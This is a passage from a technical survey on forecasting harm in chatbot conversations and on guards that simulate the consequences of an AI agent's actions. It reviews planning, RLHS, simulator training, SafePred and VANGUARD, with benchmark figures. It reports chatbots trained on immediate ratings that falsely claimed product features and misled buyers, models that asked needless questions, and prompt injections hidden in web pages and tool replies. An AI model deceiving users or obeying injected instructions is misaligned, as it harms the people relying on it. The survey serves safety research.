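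The table's figures apply to real traffic only if both rates carry over, and they may not. The team wrote the harmless conversations to resemble harmful ones, whereas most real users ask about things like recipes or spreadsheets, so the true false alarm rate could be much lower. Long conversations could raise it, since every turn is another opportunity for a false alarm. The rate was 5.3% for conversations of up to three turns and 19.3% for those of eight or more. It also varied by subject, from 2.4% for misinformation and hate to 24.6% for privacy. A silent run on real traffic, like the one Anthropic did, would show which effect is larger.

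Whether 7% is good enough depends on what the alarm does. If it ends the conversation, the operator cuts off about 14 harmless conversations for each harmful one it stops. But 7% is quite good if the alarm only starts a slower, more careful check, as the probe's alarms do, because it is seven times the share of harmful conversations in the traffic as a whole.

### Predicting when people turn hostile

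Researchers have worked for longer on a similar problem in conversations between people, where there are real outcomes to predict. In the Conversations Gone Awry task, a model follows an online discussion and predicts whether it will end in a personal attack. *Trouble on the Horizon* (2019) introduced a model that updates its prediction after each comment. The paper describes the difficulty as an unknown horizon, because nobody can tell in advance when an attack will come or whether the discussion is about to end peacefully. After each comment, the model must therefore either warn on little evidence or wait and risk warning too late.

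Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, measured how much harder it is to forecast a hostile comment than to detect one. They used discussions between Wikipedia editors, half of which ended in an attack. A small language model reached 95.5% accuracy when trained on input that included the hostile comment, and 65.4% when trained on input that ended just before it. Guessing would give 50%.

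Larger models have improved on this only modestly. In *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025) compared 13 models on 19,578 discussions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Half the discussions ended with a comment that moderators removed for hostility, and the team matched the two halves by topic and length. The best model, with 9 billion parameters, was 71.0% accurate, compared with 62.8% for the 2019 model. It caught 76.1% of the hostile endings, an average of 3.9 comments in advance, but also raised an alarm in 34.2% of the discussions that stayed civil. If only 1% of discussions turned hostile, about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

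Much of that accuracy may not come from forecasting. When Tran and colleagues gave the best model only the latest comment each time, without the discussion before it, accuracy fell by just 2.3 points. But the model became worse at withdrawing alarms, and its withdrawals went from being right slightly more than half the time to less than half. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, trace the problem to training, which uses only the moment just before the final comment. Models therefore learn to recognise present tension but little about how it develops.

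People seem to decide when to raise an alarm differently from models. Kim and colleagues had nine volunteers read discussions one comment at a time and make that decision. In the second round, they raised false alarms in 15.6% of the civil discussions, compared with 36.2% for the best model on the same sample, at similar overall accuracy. They also caught fewer of the attacks (55.6%). The sample is tiny (15.6% is 7 judgments out of 45). The volunteers held back when tension was about to fade. It dropped right after only 24% of their alarms, compared with 61% of the model's. They were not simply waiting for more tension, since on average they raised alarms at a lower estimated level than the model did.

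The team then tried to imitate this with a small amount of simulation. Whenever the model was about to raise an alarm, a language model wrote ten possible next comments, and the system waited if at least eight of them would have brought the score back below the threshold. False alarms fell from 34.3% to 26.7% and recall fell from 76.1% to 68.4%, while accuracy stayed at 70.9%. Raising the alarm threshold without any simulation gives the same false alarm rate, with a recall of 66.8%. The simulated comments therefore gained 1.6 points of recall, or perhaps a little more, since the team chose the higher threshold using the test data. Averaging the scores of the simulated comments, instead of using them to decide when to wait, didn't help.

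Zhang and colleagues found a larger benefit when they generated five continuations of each Wikipedia discussion and took a majority vote. Accuracy rose from 64.5% to 71.4% when one comment remained. Simulation gave almost no gain when only the first two comments were available, which is when an early warning would be most valuable. Accuracy there went from 56.0% to 54.5% with one classifier and from 55.6% to 56.4% with another.

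### Two replies that both look harmless

All of these systems can score a draft. A developer can add reply A to the medicine conversation, run RECAST, then do the same with reply B and compare the results. Tran and colleagues describe ConvoWizard, a similar tool for people, which shows users how likely their discussion is to turn hostile and whether the reply they are drafting would add to the tension.

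An output classifier would probably call both A and B safe, and any small difference between their scores would reflect wording, so the comparison is much less informative than it appears. RECAST does look ahead, but only to the chatbot's next unsafe response, so it would not count a relapse after the conversation as a failure.

Training on the right outcome would not be enough either, because the data don't include what would have happened after a different reply. Suppose chatbots mostly sent users to a doctor when the conversation had already become worrying. A forecaster trained on those conversations could rate B as riskier than A, because replies like B tend to appear in conversations that go wrong. RECAST's harmless counterparts don't solve this, because the two versions differ in the user's messages as well as the chatbot's.

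A developer who wants to find out what difference the reply makes needs at least two continuations of the same conversation, one after A and one after B. Logs of real conversations almost never contain such a pair. A simulator can produce as many pairs as the developer has time to run, provided its simulated user reacts to A and B roughly as the real user would.

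## Simulating how the conversation would continue

To compare replies A and B to the medicine question, a developer adds each one to the same conversation and has the user simulator and the chatbot continue it several times, usually for a few turns. A judge scores each branch at the end or after every turn, and the system compares the average scores for A and B. Everything except the reply is the same, so with enough branches, a difference in the averages must come from the reply. But the comparison still relies on simulated users. The real user hasn't said which medicine they stopped, so the simulator has to fill in that detail. If the medicine is hay fever tablets in nearly every branch, A will look safe whichever medicine the real user stopped.

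### The conversation as a decision process

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Broaden Your Scope! Efficient Multi-Turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space*, describe the problem as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for choosing actions whose results are partly random. It has five ingredients:

- The state $s$ is the conversation so far, ending with a message from the user.
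- The action $a$ is the chatbot's reply.
- The transition $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the user answers reply $a$ in the way that produces the longer conversation $s'$.
- The reward $R(s,a,s')$ is the score for that turn. If the aim is safety, it can be the harm with a minus sign.
- The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later turns.

The best reply is then

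$$a^*=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr],$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of continuing from $s'$:

$$V(s')=\max_{a'}\sum_{s''}T(s',a',s'')\,\bigl[R(s',a',s'')+\gamma V(s'')\bigr].$$

The value of a reply is an average over every answer the user might give to it, weighted by how likely each answer is. For each answer, the amount averaged is the score of that turn plus the value of what follows.

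When the reward is about harm, a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$ counts a harm that appears twenty turns later at only 12% of its severity ($0.9^{20}\approx0.12$), although a relapse is just as serious when it comes up late. If the horizon is only a few turns, a developer can set $\gamma$ to 1.

The $\max$ inside $V$ assumes that the chatbot will give the best available reply at every later turn. That is reasonable if the system plans again at each turn. If it checks only the present reply and then lets the chatbot carry on as usual, $V$ should average over the replies the chatbot would normally give. Keeping the $\max$ would then underestimate the risk, because $V$ would treat a dangerous turn as recoverable even if the chatbot is unlikely to give the replies needed to recover. Pandya and colleagues' driving guard missed unsafe moves for a similar reason.

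Nobody can calculate these sums in full. Even if the chatbot had only five possible replies at each turn and the user only five possible answers, six turns would allow 244 million different conversations ($25^6$).

### Spending a limited number of branches

*Monte Carlo tree search*, a method best known from programs that play Go, explores the most promising part of this tree. Each round adds one branch in four steps:

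1. Selection: starting from the present conversation, the search follows the replies with the highest priority until it reaches one it has not tried.
2. Expansion: the simulator answers that reply, and the search adds the new conversation to the tree.
3. Simulation: the conversation runs on to the horizon with randomly chosen replies.
4. Update: the search adds the branch's total score to the running average of every reply on the path.

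The priority of reply $a$ in conversation $s$ is

$$Q(s,a)+\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the reply's average score so far, $N(s)$ is the number of branches that have passed through the conversation, and $N(s,a)$ is the number that used this reply. The square root is a bonus for replies that the search has neglected, and $\lambda$ sets its size.

Suppose a harmless ending to the medicine conversation scores 1, a harmful one scores 0, and $\lambda=1$. After ten branches for each reply, one of A's has ended in harm, so A averages 0.9 while B and C average 1.0. All three have a bonus of 0.58. If B and C keep producing only harmless endings, each gets five more branches before the search returns to A. With $\lambda=0.1$, the bonus is so small that the search would not return to A until it had run about 36,000 branches. $\lambda$ therefore has to suit the scale of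 the scores.

This method finds the best reply efficiently but measures the danger of the others poorly, because the riskiest replies get the fewest branches. That hardly matters if the system will show B anyway. But if a developer wants a calibrated probability of harm for A, perhaps to compare it with a blocking threshold, it is better to give every reply a fixed number of branches.

Either way, generating the text takes the most time, because every simulated turn requires a language model to write one message as the user and another as the chatbot. Chen, Niu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yu, Chen and Yu in which tree search needed 740 seconds per turn to plan reasonably well in a goal-directed dialogue. That is about twelve minutes, which is too long to make a user wait for a reply.

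### Planning without writing the text

Chen, Niu and colleagues built SCOPE, a system that searches the tree without generating the simulated messages. They motivate it with two possible answers to the same user. Both pass Meta's Llama Guard 2 classifier, so a system that checks only the answers would not favor either. But when the conversation continues in simulation, one of the answers sometimes leads the user to write something harmful, because talk of vapes can turn into talk of drugs.

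SCOPE represents each conversation as an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places a text at a point in space, with similar texts close together. The embedding comes from the second-to-last layer of Llama Guard 2 and has 4,096 numbers. As a conversation grows, its point moves. The team trained small neural networks to predict these moves, using a large public collection of real conversations with chatbots. One set of four networks predicts where the chatbot's reply will move the point, and another set of four predicts where the user's answer will move it. Having four networks in each set lets the system sample different moves from the same point. The team trained the networks only once, which took six to eight hours on a single graphics processor.

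In use, the chatbot drafts five replies, and SCOPE converts each one into a move. Tree search then runs entirely on predicted moves. The last layer of Llama Guard 2 turns each point into a harm score, and the reward for a turn is the change in that score. When time runs out, the system shows the reply with the highest average reward.

SCOPE simulated a branch six turns deep in 0.18 seconds, while a search in which a language model wrote out the messages took 16.63 seconds. SCOPE also earned higher rewards with one second of planning than the text-based search did with 70 seconds, so the team describes it as 70 times faster.

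The same timings imply that neither search ran many branches. At 16.63 seconds per branch, the text-based search could run about four in 70 seconds, fewer than one for each of the five candidates. SCOPE could run five or six in one second. The comparison shows that fast branches are better than slow ones when there is very little time. It provides little evidence about whether the learned moves predict a conversation as well as written messages do, since the text-based search ran too few branches to perform well.

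In one test, the opening lines came from a collection of everyday dialogues that the move predictors had not seen. Each conversation lasted five turns, and the team compared the results with those from choosing a reply at random:

| Method | What it examines | Safety score, relative to random | Length of the user's messages in tokens, relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation | The candidate alone | +18 ± 7.9 | −72 ± 7.5 |
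| One simulated step | Five possible user answers to each candidate | −11 ± 14.5 | +37 ± 10 |
| SCOPE, 3 seconds | Predicted moves over several turns | +41 ± 5.1 | +148 ± 15 |

Simulating a single step gave less safe conversations than not simulating, and it was no better than choosing at random. One likely reason is that a Llama model wrote the simulated answers, while the user in the test was Mistral NeMo, which the team chose because it lacks moderation. If the simulated users are politer than the real ones, simulation can easily lead to worse choices than not simulating.

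No real people took part in the tests, and the results also depend on an unusual chatbot. It was instructed to continue even if the topic was unsafe, harmful or illegal, so SCOPE had more harm to avoid than it would have with an ordinary chatbot.

Chen, Niu and colleagues prove that planning in the embedding space selects the same reply as planning on the text if each conversation has its own point in the space, the predicted moves have the same probabilities as the real answers, and the rewards are equal in both versions. They accept that no trained model is likely to meet these conditions, but argue that errors don't matter as long as the best reply still ranks first, and that SCOPE makes up for some inaccuracy by running many more branches. However, more branches only reduce random error. If the predictor systematically underestimates how often users act on bad advice, every branch has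 the same bias. A correct ranking is enough to choose between replies, but deciding whether to block a reply at a set threshold requires calibrated scores.

A question about love at first sight suggests how such errors might look. SCOPE gave a value of −0.30 to an answer about feeling a "strong, intense connection" and −0.12 to one about getting to know the person first. It had learned that conversations containing phrases like "strong, intense connection" sometimes turn sexual. The team points out that whether this happens depends on the user, so SCOPE will sometimes avoid a good answer because similar wording has led to sexual content in other conversations.

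SCOPE's safety reward would be of little use for the medicine question because it measures harmful language, and a branch in which the user thanks the chatbot and stays off the tablets contains none. The developer would need a different reward, and the search optimises for whatever reward it is given. In other experiments, the team rewarded longer user messages as a measure of engagement, which they note is of commercial interest, and SCOPE increased message length too.

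### How many branches the medicine question needs

Suppose a developer runs 200 branches from A and 200 from B, and six of A's (3%) and one of B's (0.5%) end in a serious relapse. A standard formula for small proportions gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit such a count reasonably well, of about 1.4% to 6.4% for A and 0.1% to 2.8% for B.

The two ranges overlap, which doesn't settle whether the replies differ, but a direct test is also inconclusive. If A and B were equally dangerous, each of the seven relapses would be about as likely to come from one as from the other, like a coin toss. Seven tosses split 6 to 1 or more unevenly in 16 of 128 possible outcomes, or about one time in eight, so the four hundred branches give only weak evidence that one reply is more dangerous than the other.

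The table below shows how many branches a developer would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. It uses the invented risks from the cost example, in which refusal C had a 1% chance of harm, and the two speeds that Chen, Niu and colleagues measured. It assumes the branches run one after another.

| Comparison | True rates | Branches per reply | Time, written messages | Time, SCOPE's predicted moves |
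|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3% and 0.5% | about 430 | 4 hours | 2.6 minutes |
| A and C | 3% and 1% | about 760 | 7 hours | 4.6 minutes |
| B and C | 0.5% and 1% | about 4,700 | 43 hours | 28 minutes |

Running branches in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. A developer could run any of these comparisons before release, but at these speeds even the easiest would need a lot of hardware to run during a live conversation.

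A reply can also be risky even when no simulated branch ends in harm. If the true rate of harm is $p$, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ independent branches is $(1-p)^n$. That falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so zero harmful endings only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below roughly $3/n$. After 200 harmless branches, the rate could still be about 1.5%. At the same confidence level, a developer needs about 150 harmless branches to show that a reply is below a blocking threshold of 2%, and about 30,000 to show that the probability of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000.

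A developer can estimate risk much more precisely with the same number of branches by concentrating them where harm is likely. Suppose one user in twenty has stopped a medicine that is dangerous to stop, and only these users come to harm. If the overall risk is 3% for A and 0.5% for B, the risk within this group is 60% for A and 10% for B. If all 200 branches per reply simulate users from this group, about 120 of A's and 20 of B's will end in harm. Multiplying by one twentieth gives an overall risk of 2.7% to 3.3% for A and 0.3% to 0.7% for B, and the ranges no longer come close to overlapping. The developer has to know that the group exists and how large it is. An error in its size would change both estimates in proportion, although A would still come out about six times as risky as B.

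All these intervals describe only the luck of the draw within the simulation, and leave out any bias in the simulated users.

### Training on simulated futures

A developer can also run the branches while training the chatbot. The chatbot then learns to give replies that lead to good endings, and users don't have to wait for a search. The drawback for risk assessment is that a chatbot trained to prefer B doesn't estimate how much harm A would have done, so the developer has no forecast to compare with a threshold or check for calibration.

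Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, trained a chatbot in this way to work better with people who don't state everything they want at the start. Ordinary training scores each reply on its own. Their *multiturn-aware reward* scores a reply $m$ by the average quality of the conversations that follow it:

$$\text{MR}(m\mid h,g)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P(f\mid h,m)}\bigl[R^*(h,m,f\mid g)\bigr].$$

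Here $h$ is the conversation up to the user's latest message, $g$ is the user's goal and $f$ is a simulated continuation. The conversation's score is approximately

$$R^*\approx \text{task success}+\text{judge's rating}-\min(\lambda\cdot\text{tokens},\,1),$$

so a conversation does well if it reaches the goal, engages the user and doesn't take too much reading and typing. This $\lambda$ sets the penalty for length and is unrelated to the one in tree search.

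OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played the user. The team gave it the goal, such as a finished article, and told it to be vague at first, put in little effort and make occasional mistakes. For each reply, they simulated three continuations of up to two further turns each. They then trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to favour the higher-scoring replies, using tasks in document writing, programming and mathematics.

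One of their examples resembles the choice between A and B. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies the code immediately, assuming the user wants everything in lower case and common words removed. The other asks what the user needs. A judge rating immediate helpfulness preferred the code. When two or three further turns were simulated, the question scored considerably higher, because the user's answers led to code that worked.

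The gains with simulated users were small in absolute terms. The best all-round version solved 16.5% of the mathematics problems, compared with 12.5% for the same model prompted to ask questions, and its code passed 13.0% of the time, compared with 11.0%. Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents, each with one of three assistants. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained model. Of the people who used the trained model, 56.9% rated their document "very good", compared with 39.3% for the untrained model. One participant complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", which is the same fault as in reply A.

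The training also led the model to ask unnecessary questions. On a test of questions about short stories, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%. Some users in the writing study found that it asked for information they had already given.

This reward doesn't measure harm, and even if it did, the set-up would be poor at finding rare harms. If each branch from reply A has a 3% chance of including a relapse, three branches would include one only about 9% of the time. So the study is good evidence that looking two turns ahead teaches a model to ask useful questions, but it provides almost no evidence about whether doing so makes a model safer.

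### Judging advice after its consequences

Reply A would probably get a good rating from the user, at least on the day they receive it. This is a problem for *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that someone who rates advice immediately is rating their own prediction of how it will turn out, and the chatbot can make that prediction more favourable with false promises. In their method, a model simulates what the user does and what happens as a result, and the rater judges the conversation after seeing the simulated outcome.

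The difference is easy to state formally. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the true state of the world, and $U(s,z)$ the benefit to be expected when someone in state of mind $z$ acts in world $s$. The two ratings are

$$V_{\text{immediate}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}[U(s,z)],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U(s,z)].$$

In the immediate rating, $s$ comes from $b$, the user's beliefs, which the chatbot has just influenced, while in the hindsight rating it comes from $P$, a world model that does not take the conversation as input. The chatbot can therefore raise its hindsight score only by leading the user to a better decision.

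Liang and colleagues tested this on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. The chatbot was given the features and prices of three options. The user could not see the features, and saw the prices only in some versions of the task. The user had one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable option scored 1. Another language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, simulated the users and served as the world model. It also compared pairs of conversations to produce 10,000 training examples for each task.

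Training on immediate ratings made users more satisfied with the chatbot but made the chatbot worse for them. In the shopping task, one model trained this way had an average satisfaction score of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average benefit score of −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. A model trained with hindsight scored 0.41 for satisfaction and 0.18 for benefit. The pattern was the same in the other two tasks.

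The team then recruited 200 people online. Each took on a shopping task, consulted one of two trained chatbots and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could also return the product, and the team counted returns as regret.

| Training | Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome | Benefit | Regret |
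|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people could hardly tell the two chatbots apart. This is strong evidence against treating a user's thanks, in a simulation or a log, as a sign that a reply did no harm. The study is less informative about outcomes like a relapse. Participants spent about five minutes on an imaginary purchase, and the researchers could look up the outcome in a table, but no such table exists for what happens to someone who stays off an unnamed medicine.

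Showing raters the outcome of one choice can also leave them ignorant of the alternatives. In the version of hindsight that these participants tested, people learned only about the product they bought. In one case from the paper, a model trained this way told a simulated customer that only a $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks, when a $770 one had them too. The customer chose the more expensive machine, and finding that it had the racks would not reveal that the cheaper one did as well. Someone who recovers slowly from a relapse may likewise think well of a chatbot if they never find out that one question from it would have prevented the relapse.

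### Learning the simulator's habits

A chatbot that trains against a simulated user may learn to please the simulator instead of people. Liang and colleagues reply that the world model isn't given what the chatbot said, so the chatbot cannot skew its errors. They tested this by replacing the large world model with the chatbot's own, much weaker one. The average benefit in the shopping task fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

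The argument covers the danger that a chatbot talks the judge into expecting a good outcome, but not the danger that the world model is wrong from the start. If the simulation always showed people doing well after stopping their tablets, hindsight ratings would favour A, and the chatbot would learn to agree without any deception. The argument also doesn't cover the simulated customer, who reads everything the chatbot writes and may respond differently from a real person.

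To check the simulated customers, the team had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The model agreed with the majority about which chatbot was better in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but by the same reasoning as for clean branches, the model could still disagree with the majority in up to about a quarter of scenarios. Using the majority judgment also leaves out the people who reacted differently, and they may be the ones a reply harms.

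*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports an experiment that tested the objection directly by training one assistant with a language model prompted to play a user, and another with a model trained on how people write to chatbots. The assistant trained with the role-playing model earned higher rewards from it. But real people preferred this assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time (± 4.2 points), so the training produced no improvement they could notice. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator 58.1% of the time (± 3.8).

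This is hard to reconcile with the results of Wu and colleagues, who also used a prompted model as the simulated user but whose assistant did help real people. Their simulator had unusually detailed instructions to be vague and careless, which may have made it less cooperative than most. The two studies also used different tasks, which could explain the difference instead. Role-play is evidently good enough in some cases, but a developer can't tell which ones from the training rewards.

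Making the simulator larger doesn't reliably help either. In an exploratory experiment, *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained a small customer-service agent with either a 20-billion- or a 120-billion-parameter model as the user. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better with the simulator it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 percentage points. This is only weak evidence of overfitting, because the differences amount to about four and nine of 102 attempts (34 test tasks, three attempts each) and each simulator was used in only one training run. Which simulator produced the better agent also depended on when training stopped.

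*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) provides larger-scale evidence that training with a better simulator produces skills that carry over. Ready-made language models tend to be more cooperative than real users, so the team trained a simulator on human conversations and on people's explanations of why they wrote what they did. They also taught it 13 awkward habits, such as changing the requirements bit by bit. Agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with nine simulators that were new to both groups, although all nine were models rather than people.

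These results imply that a chatbot trained with a simulator will have adapted to that simulator's habits, so a risk forecast made with the same simulator will probably understate the harm. The 2026 study of role-playing users found that developers can expose much of this problem with little effort by testing the chatbot on simulators it did not train with. In the study, such tests reproduced the gap that appeared with real people.

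## Simulating what an agent's action would do

An agent changes files, accounts or machines directly and immediately, whereas a chatbot's bad reply does harm only if somebody acts on it. A forecast of an agent's action can therefore predict how software will respond rather than what a user will do. In principle this is easier, because most programs respond to the same command in the same way. It is still difficult because the damage often appears much later, in a part of the system unrelated to the current task.

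The system-wide Python upgrade, for example, breaks other programs only when they next run. Chen and colleagues also mention an agent that deletes log files to free some disk space, and nobody misses the files until an auditor tries to find out what happened on the machine. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sets up a graphics program which depends on an older driver. In a later task, the agent plans to install a newer driver to train a model, which would break the earlier setup. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public link.

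Deleting logs is risky regardless of what the agent did before, but installing a driver or creating a link is usually fine and becomes harmful here only because of an earlier step. A reactive guard can't distinguish these harmful installs and links from routine ones.

Researchers have found at least four ways to build guards that predict this kind of damage. The guards differ in the form of their predictions, which may be a paragraph of text, a list of numbers or a single probability, and in where they get information about consequences.

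### Asking a language model what would happen

SafePred, the guard that Chen and colleagues built, consults a general-purpose language model before every action. The model receives:

- the current screen, as a structured list of windows, buttons and fields
- the action that the agent proposes
- the user's task and the agent's current plan
- up to seven of the most recent steps
- the rules extracted from the safety policy

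The model makes two predictions. The short-term prediction covers what will change on the screen, such as a dialog box opening. The long-term prediction covers whether the action brings the task closer to completion, whether anyone can undo its effects, and whether it makes a later step impossible. The model then lists the rules that these outcomes would break, and a fixed formula converts the list into a risk score.

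If the score is at or below a threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, the model explains what would go wrong and suggests an alternative. The agent then revises its plan and proposes another action, which goes through the same check. The published algorithm limits the number of attempts but doesn't specify what happens after the last one. This omission matters because stopping halfway through a repair could be as harmful as going on.

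In one test case, an agent was about to run a script with administrator rights. The guard predicted that the agent would enter "password" as a placeholder password, which could then end up in logs or shared code. After the warning, the agent stopped at the password prompt and waited for a person.

The team tested SafePred with a GPT-4o agent on two benchmarks. In OS-Harm, the agent works in ordinary desktop programs, where it may encounter planted instructions or make harmful mistakes of its own. In WASP, hostile instructions are planted in web pages. A language model judged whether the agent complied with the safety policy.

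| Protection | OS-Harm: complied | OS-Harm: task completed | WASP: complied | WASP: task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| Safety instructions in the agent's prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard, a reactive guard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred has the best score in every column. On OS-Harm, its compliance score is only four points higher than that achieved by putting a few general instructions in the prompt, although those instructions also made the agent complete fewer tasks. The team took the safety rules from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so the rules probably fit the tests better than an operator's policy would fit real work.

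Most of these tasks involve immediate risks. The team classed all the WASP tasks and 56 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks as short-term. For the long-term tasks, which a predictive guard is meant for, the paper gives a completion rate of 35.0% with SafePred and 22.7% without a guard. The 35.0% can't be right, because the paper lists 44 long-term tasks and 35% of 44 is 15.4. The other percentages in the column fit 44 tasks, and 35.0% is also the rate for all the OS-Harm tasks together.

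With SafePred, the agent completed 35 of the 100 tasks, including 42.9%, or 24, of the 56 short-term tasks. That leaves 11 of the 44 long-term tasks, or 25.0%. The unguarded agent completed 10 long-term tasks, so the apparent gain of 12 percentage points is probably a gain of one task.

Compliance on the long-term tasks rose from 41 to 44 of 44 with the guard. If the guard made no difference, three violations would all fall on the unguarded side about one time in eight. The team also tested the guard with one component removed at a time. Without the long-term prediction, compliance and completion on these tasks fell back to the level of an agent with no guard. This is consistent with a real effect, but the comparison also depends on only a handful of tasks.

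Several guards then labeled individual steps in recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 89.5% for HarmonyGuard, the best reactive guard. SafePred raised false alarms on 4.5% of safe steps. The classifier gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which applies a written policy to a text, had the lowest false-alarm rate, at 2.5%. Predicting consequences thus added about one point of accuracy on a benchmark where the danger is usually already visible.

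Simulation also takes a lot of computation. On OS-Harm, the guarded agent used 86% more tokens than the unguarded one and took three times as long, although HarmonyGuard was just as slow. To reduce the computation, Chen and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate the predictions of larger ones. With this model as the guard, compliance was 94.0%, a percentage point lower than with safety instructions in the prompt. But the agent completed 23% of the tasks, compared with 16% when it was given the instructions. Because the training examples came from OS-Harm, results on unfamiliar tasks could be worse.

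### Training a guard to anticipate

General-purpose models are not specifically trained to predict how an agent's work will go wrong, so Xiong and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, VANGUARD, to do this. It first writes a short summary of what the agent will probably do next, then uses that summary and the history so far to label the run safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Only the "unsafe" label blocks the action.

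Training requires records of many runs from start to finish, including harmful runs that nobody would want to carry out, so the team simulated them. One group of models wrote a task, descriptions of the available tools and a criterion for harm. Another model played the agent, while a simulator invented the tools' replies and, in some runs, hid malicious instructions in them. A reviewing model rejected runs that were incomplete or didn't show the intended risk. GPT-5.5 then chose decision points in each run, labelled the part before each point and summarised what came after. This produced 75,180 examples, of which 34,100 were safe.

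For every example, the model writes eight summaries and gives eight verdicts on each. A verdict earns 0.9 for the right label and 0.1 for the right format. The reward for a summary is

$$r = 0.5\cdot\text{similarity to the true future} + 0.5\cdot u,$$

where $u$ is the average reward of the eight verdicts that relied on it. Suppose a summary has a similarity of 0.6, and six of its eight verdicts have the right label. If all eight are in the right format, $u$ is $0.9\times0.75+0.1=0.775$ and the summary earns about 0.69. Training thus favours summaries that are accurate and also help with the verdict. A summary that describes nine harmless steps perfectly and leaves out a transfer of customer data is very similar to the true future, but it is of little use to a guard.

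The team tested VANGUARD on an agent built on Qwen3-32B. The table gives the share of test runs that ended in harm, which the paper calls attack success, although some LPS-Bench tasks involve no attacker.

| Benchmark | No guard | Best of six other defences | VANGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 16.6% | 6.2% | 5.4% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 29.3% | 10.2% | 6.8% |
| AgentLAB | 28.8% | 12.3% | 8.8% |
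| LPS-Bench | 84.2% | 32.3% | 7.5% |

The mean falls from 0.397 without a guard to 0.071 with VANGUARD. LPS-Bench, which tests planning over many steps, accounts for almost 60% of the reduction, which fits the claim that anticipation helps most with delayed harm. However, the team measured the agent's usefulness only on AgentDojo, where it completed 68.0% of 97 harmless tasks with or without the guard. A guard that blocked every action would score a perfect 0% on the other three benchmarks, so the very low figure for LPS-Bench could reflect a good deal of unnecessary blocking.

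The ablations are more informative about whether the forecast itself matters. They cover AgentDojo, AgentLAB and LPS-Bench:

| Version of the guard | Mean attack success | Harmless AgentDojo tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7.2% | 68.0% |
| No training in anticipation | 14.9% | 52.6% |
| Trained, but writes no summary in use | 12.3% | 55.7% |
| Receives a summary of the true future | 5.2% | 68.0% |
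| Rewarded only for accurate summaries | 14.5% | 35.1% |

Without anticipation, twice as many attacks succeed and the agent completes fewer harmless tasks, so the benefit doesn't come from the guard simply blocking more often. The version given the true future is impossible in real use, but it shows roughly how much a perfect forecast would add. It lowers attack success by only two more points, to 5.2%. The remaining successes must come mostly from errors of judgement, where the guard has the right description of what will happen and still fails to block it. Better simulation would not fix these errors, though clearer rules might.

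Rewarding accuracy alone gave no more protection than leaving anticipation out, and the agent completed far fewer harmless tasks. This suggests that judging a simulator only by how closely its text resembles real events can be misleading. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because the team trained and evaluated each version only once.

Early forecasts were much less reliable. When VANGUARD could read only the first quarter of each run, the mean attack success rate was 28.0%. It fell to 17.5% with half the run and 7.2% with all of it. On LPS-Bench, 49.8% of attacks succeeded when VANGUARD had a quarter of the run, compared with 33.2% for a Qwen3Guard classifier that makes no forecast. Most of VANGUARD's advantage on that benchmark comes from evidence later in the run.

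A long history can make the guard miss a risk, because the team cut the visible part of each run to 6,000 characters, or roughly a thousand words. In the driver example, the guard needs to connect the new driver with the graphics program from an earlier task. If the record of that task is cut, the new driver will look like a routine upgrade.

### Predicting a state instead of a text

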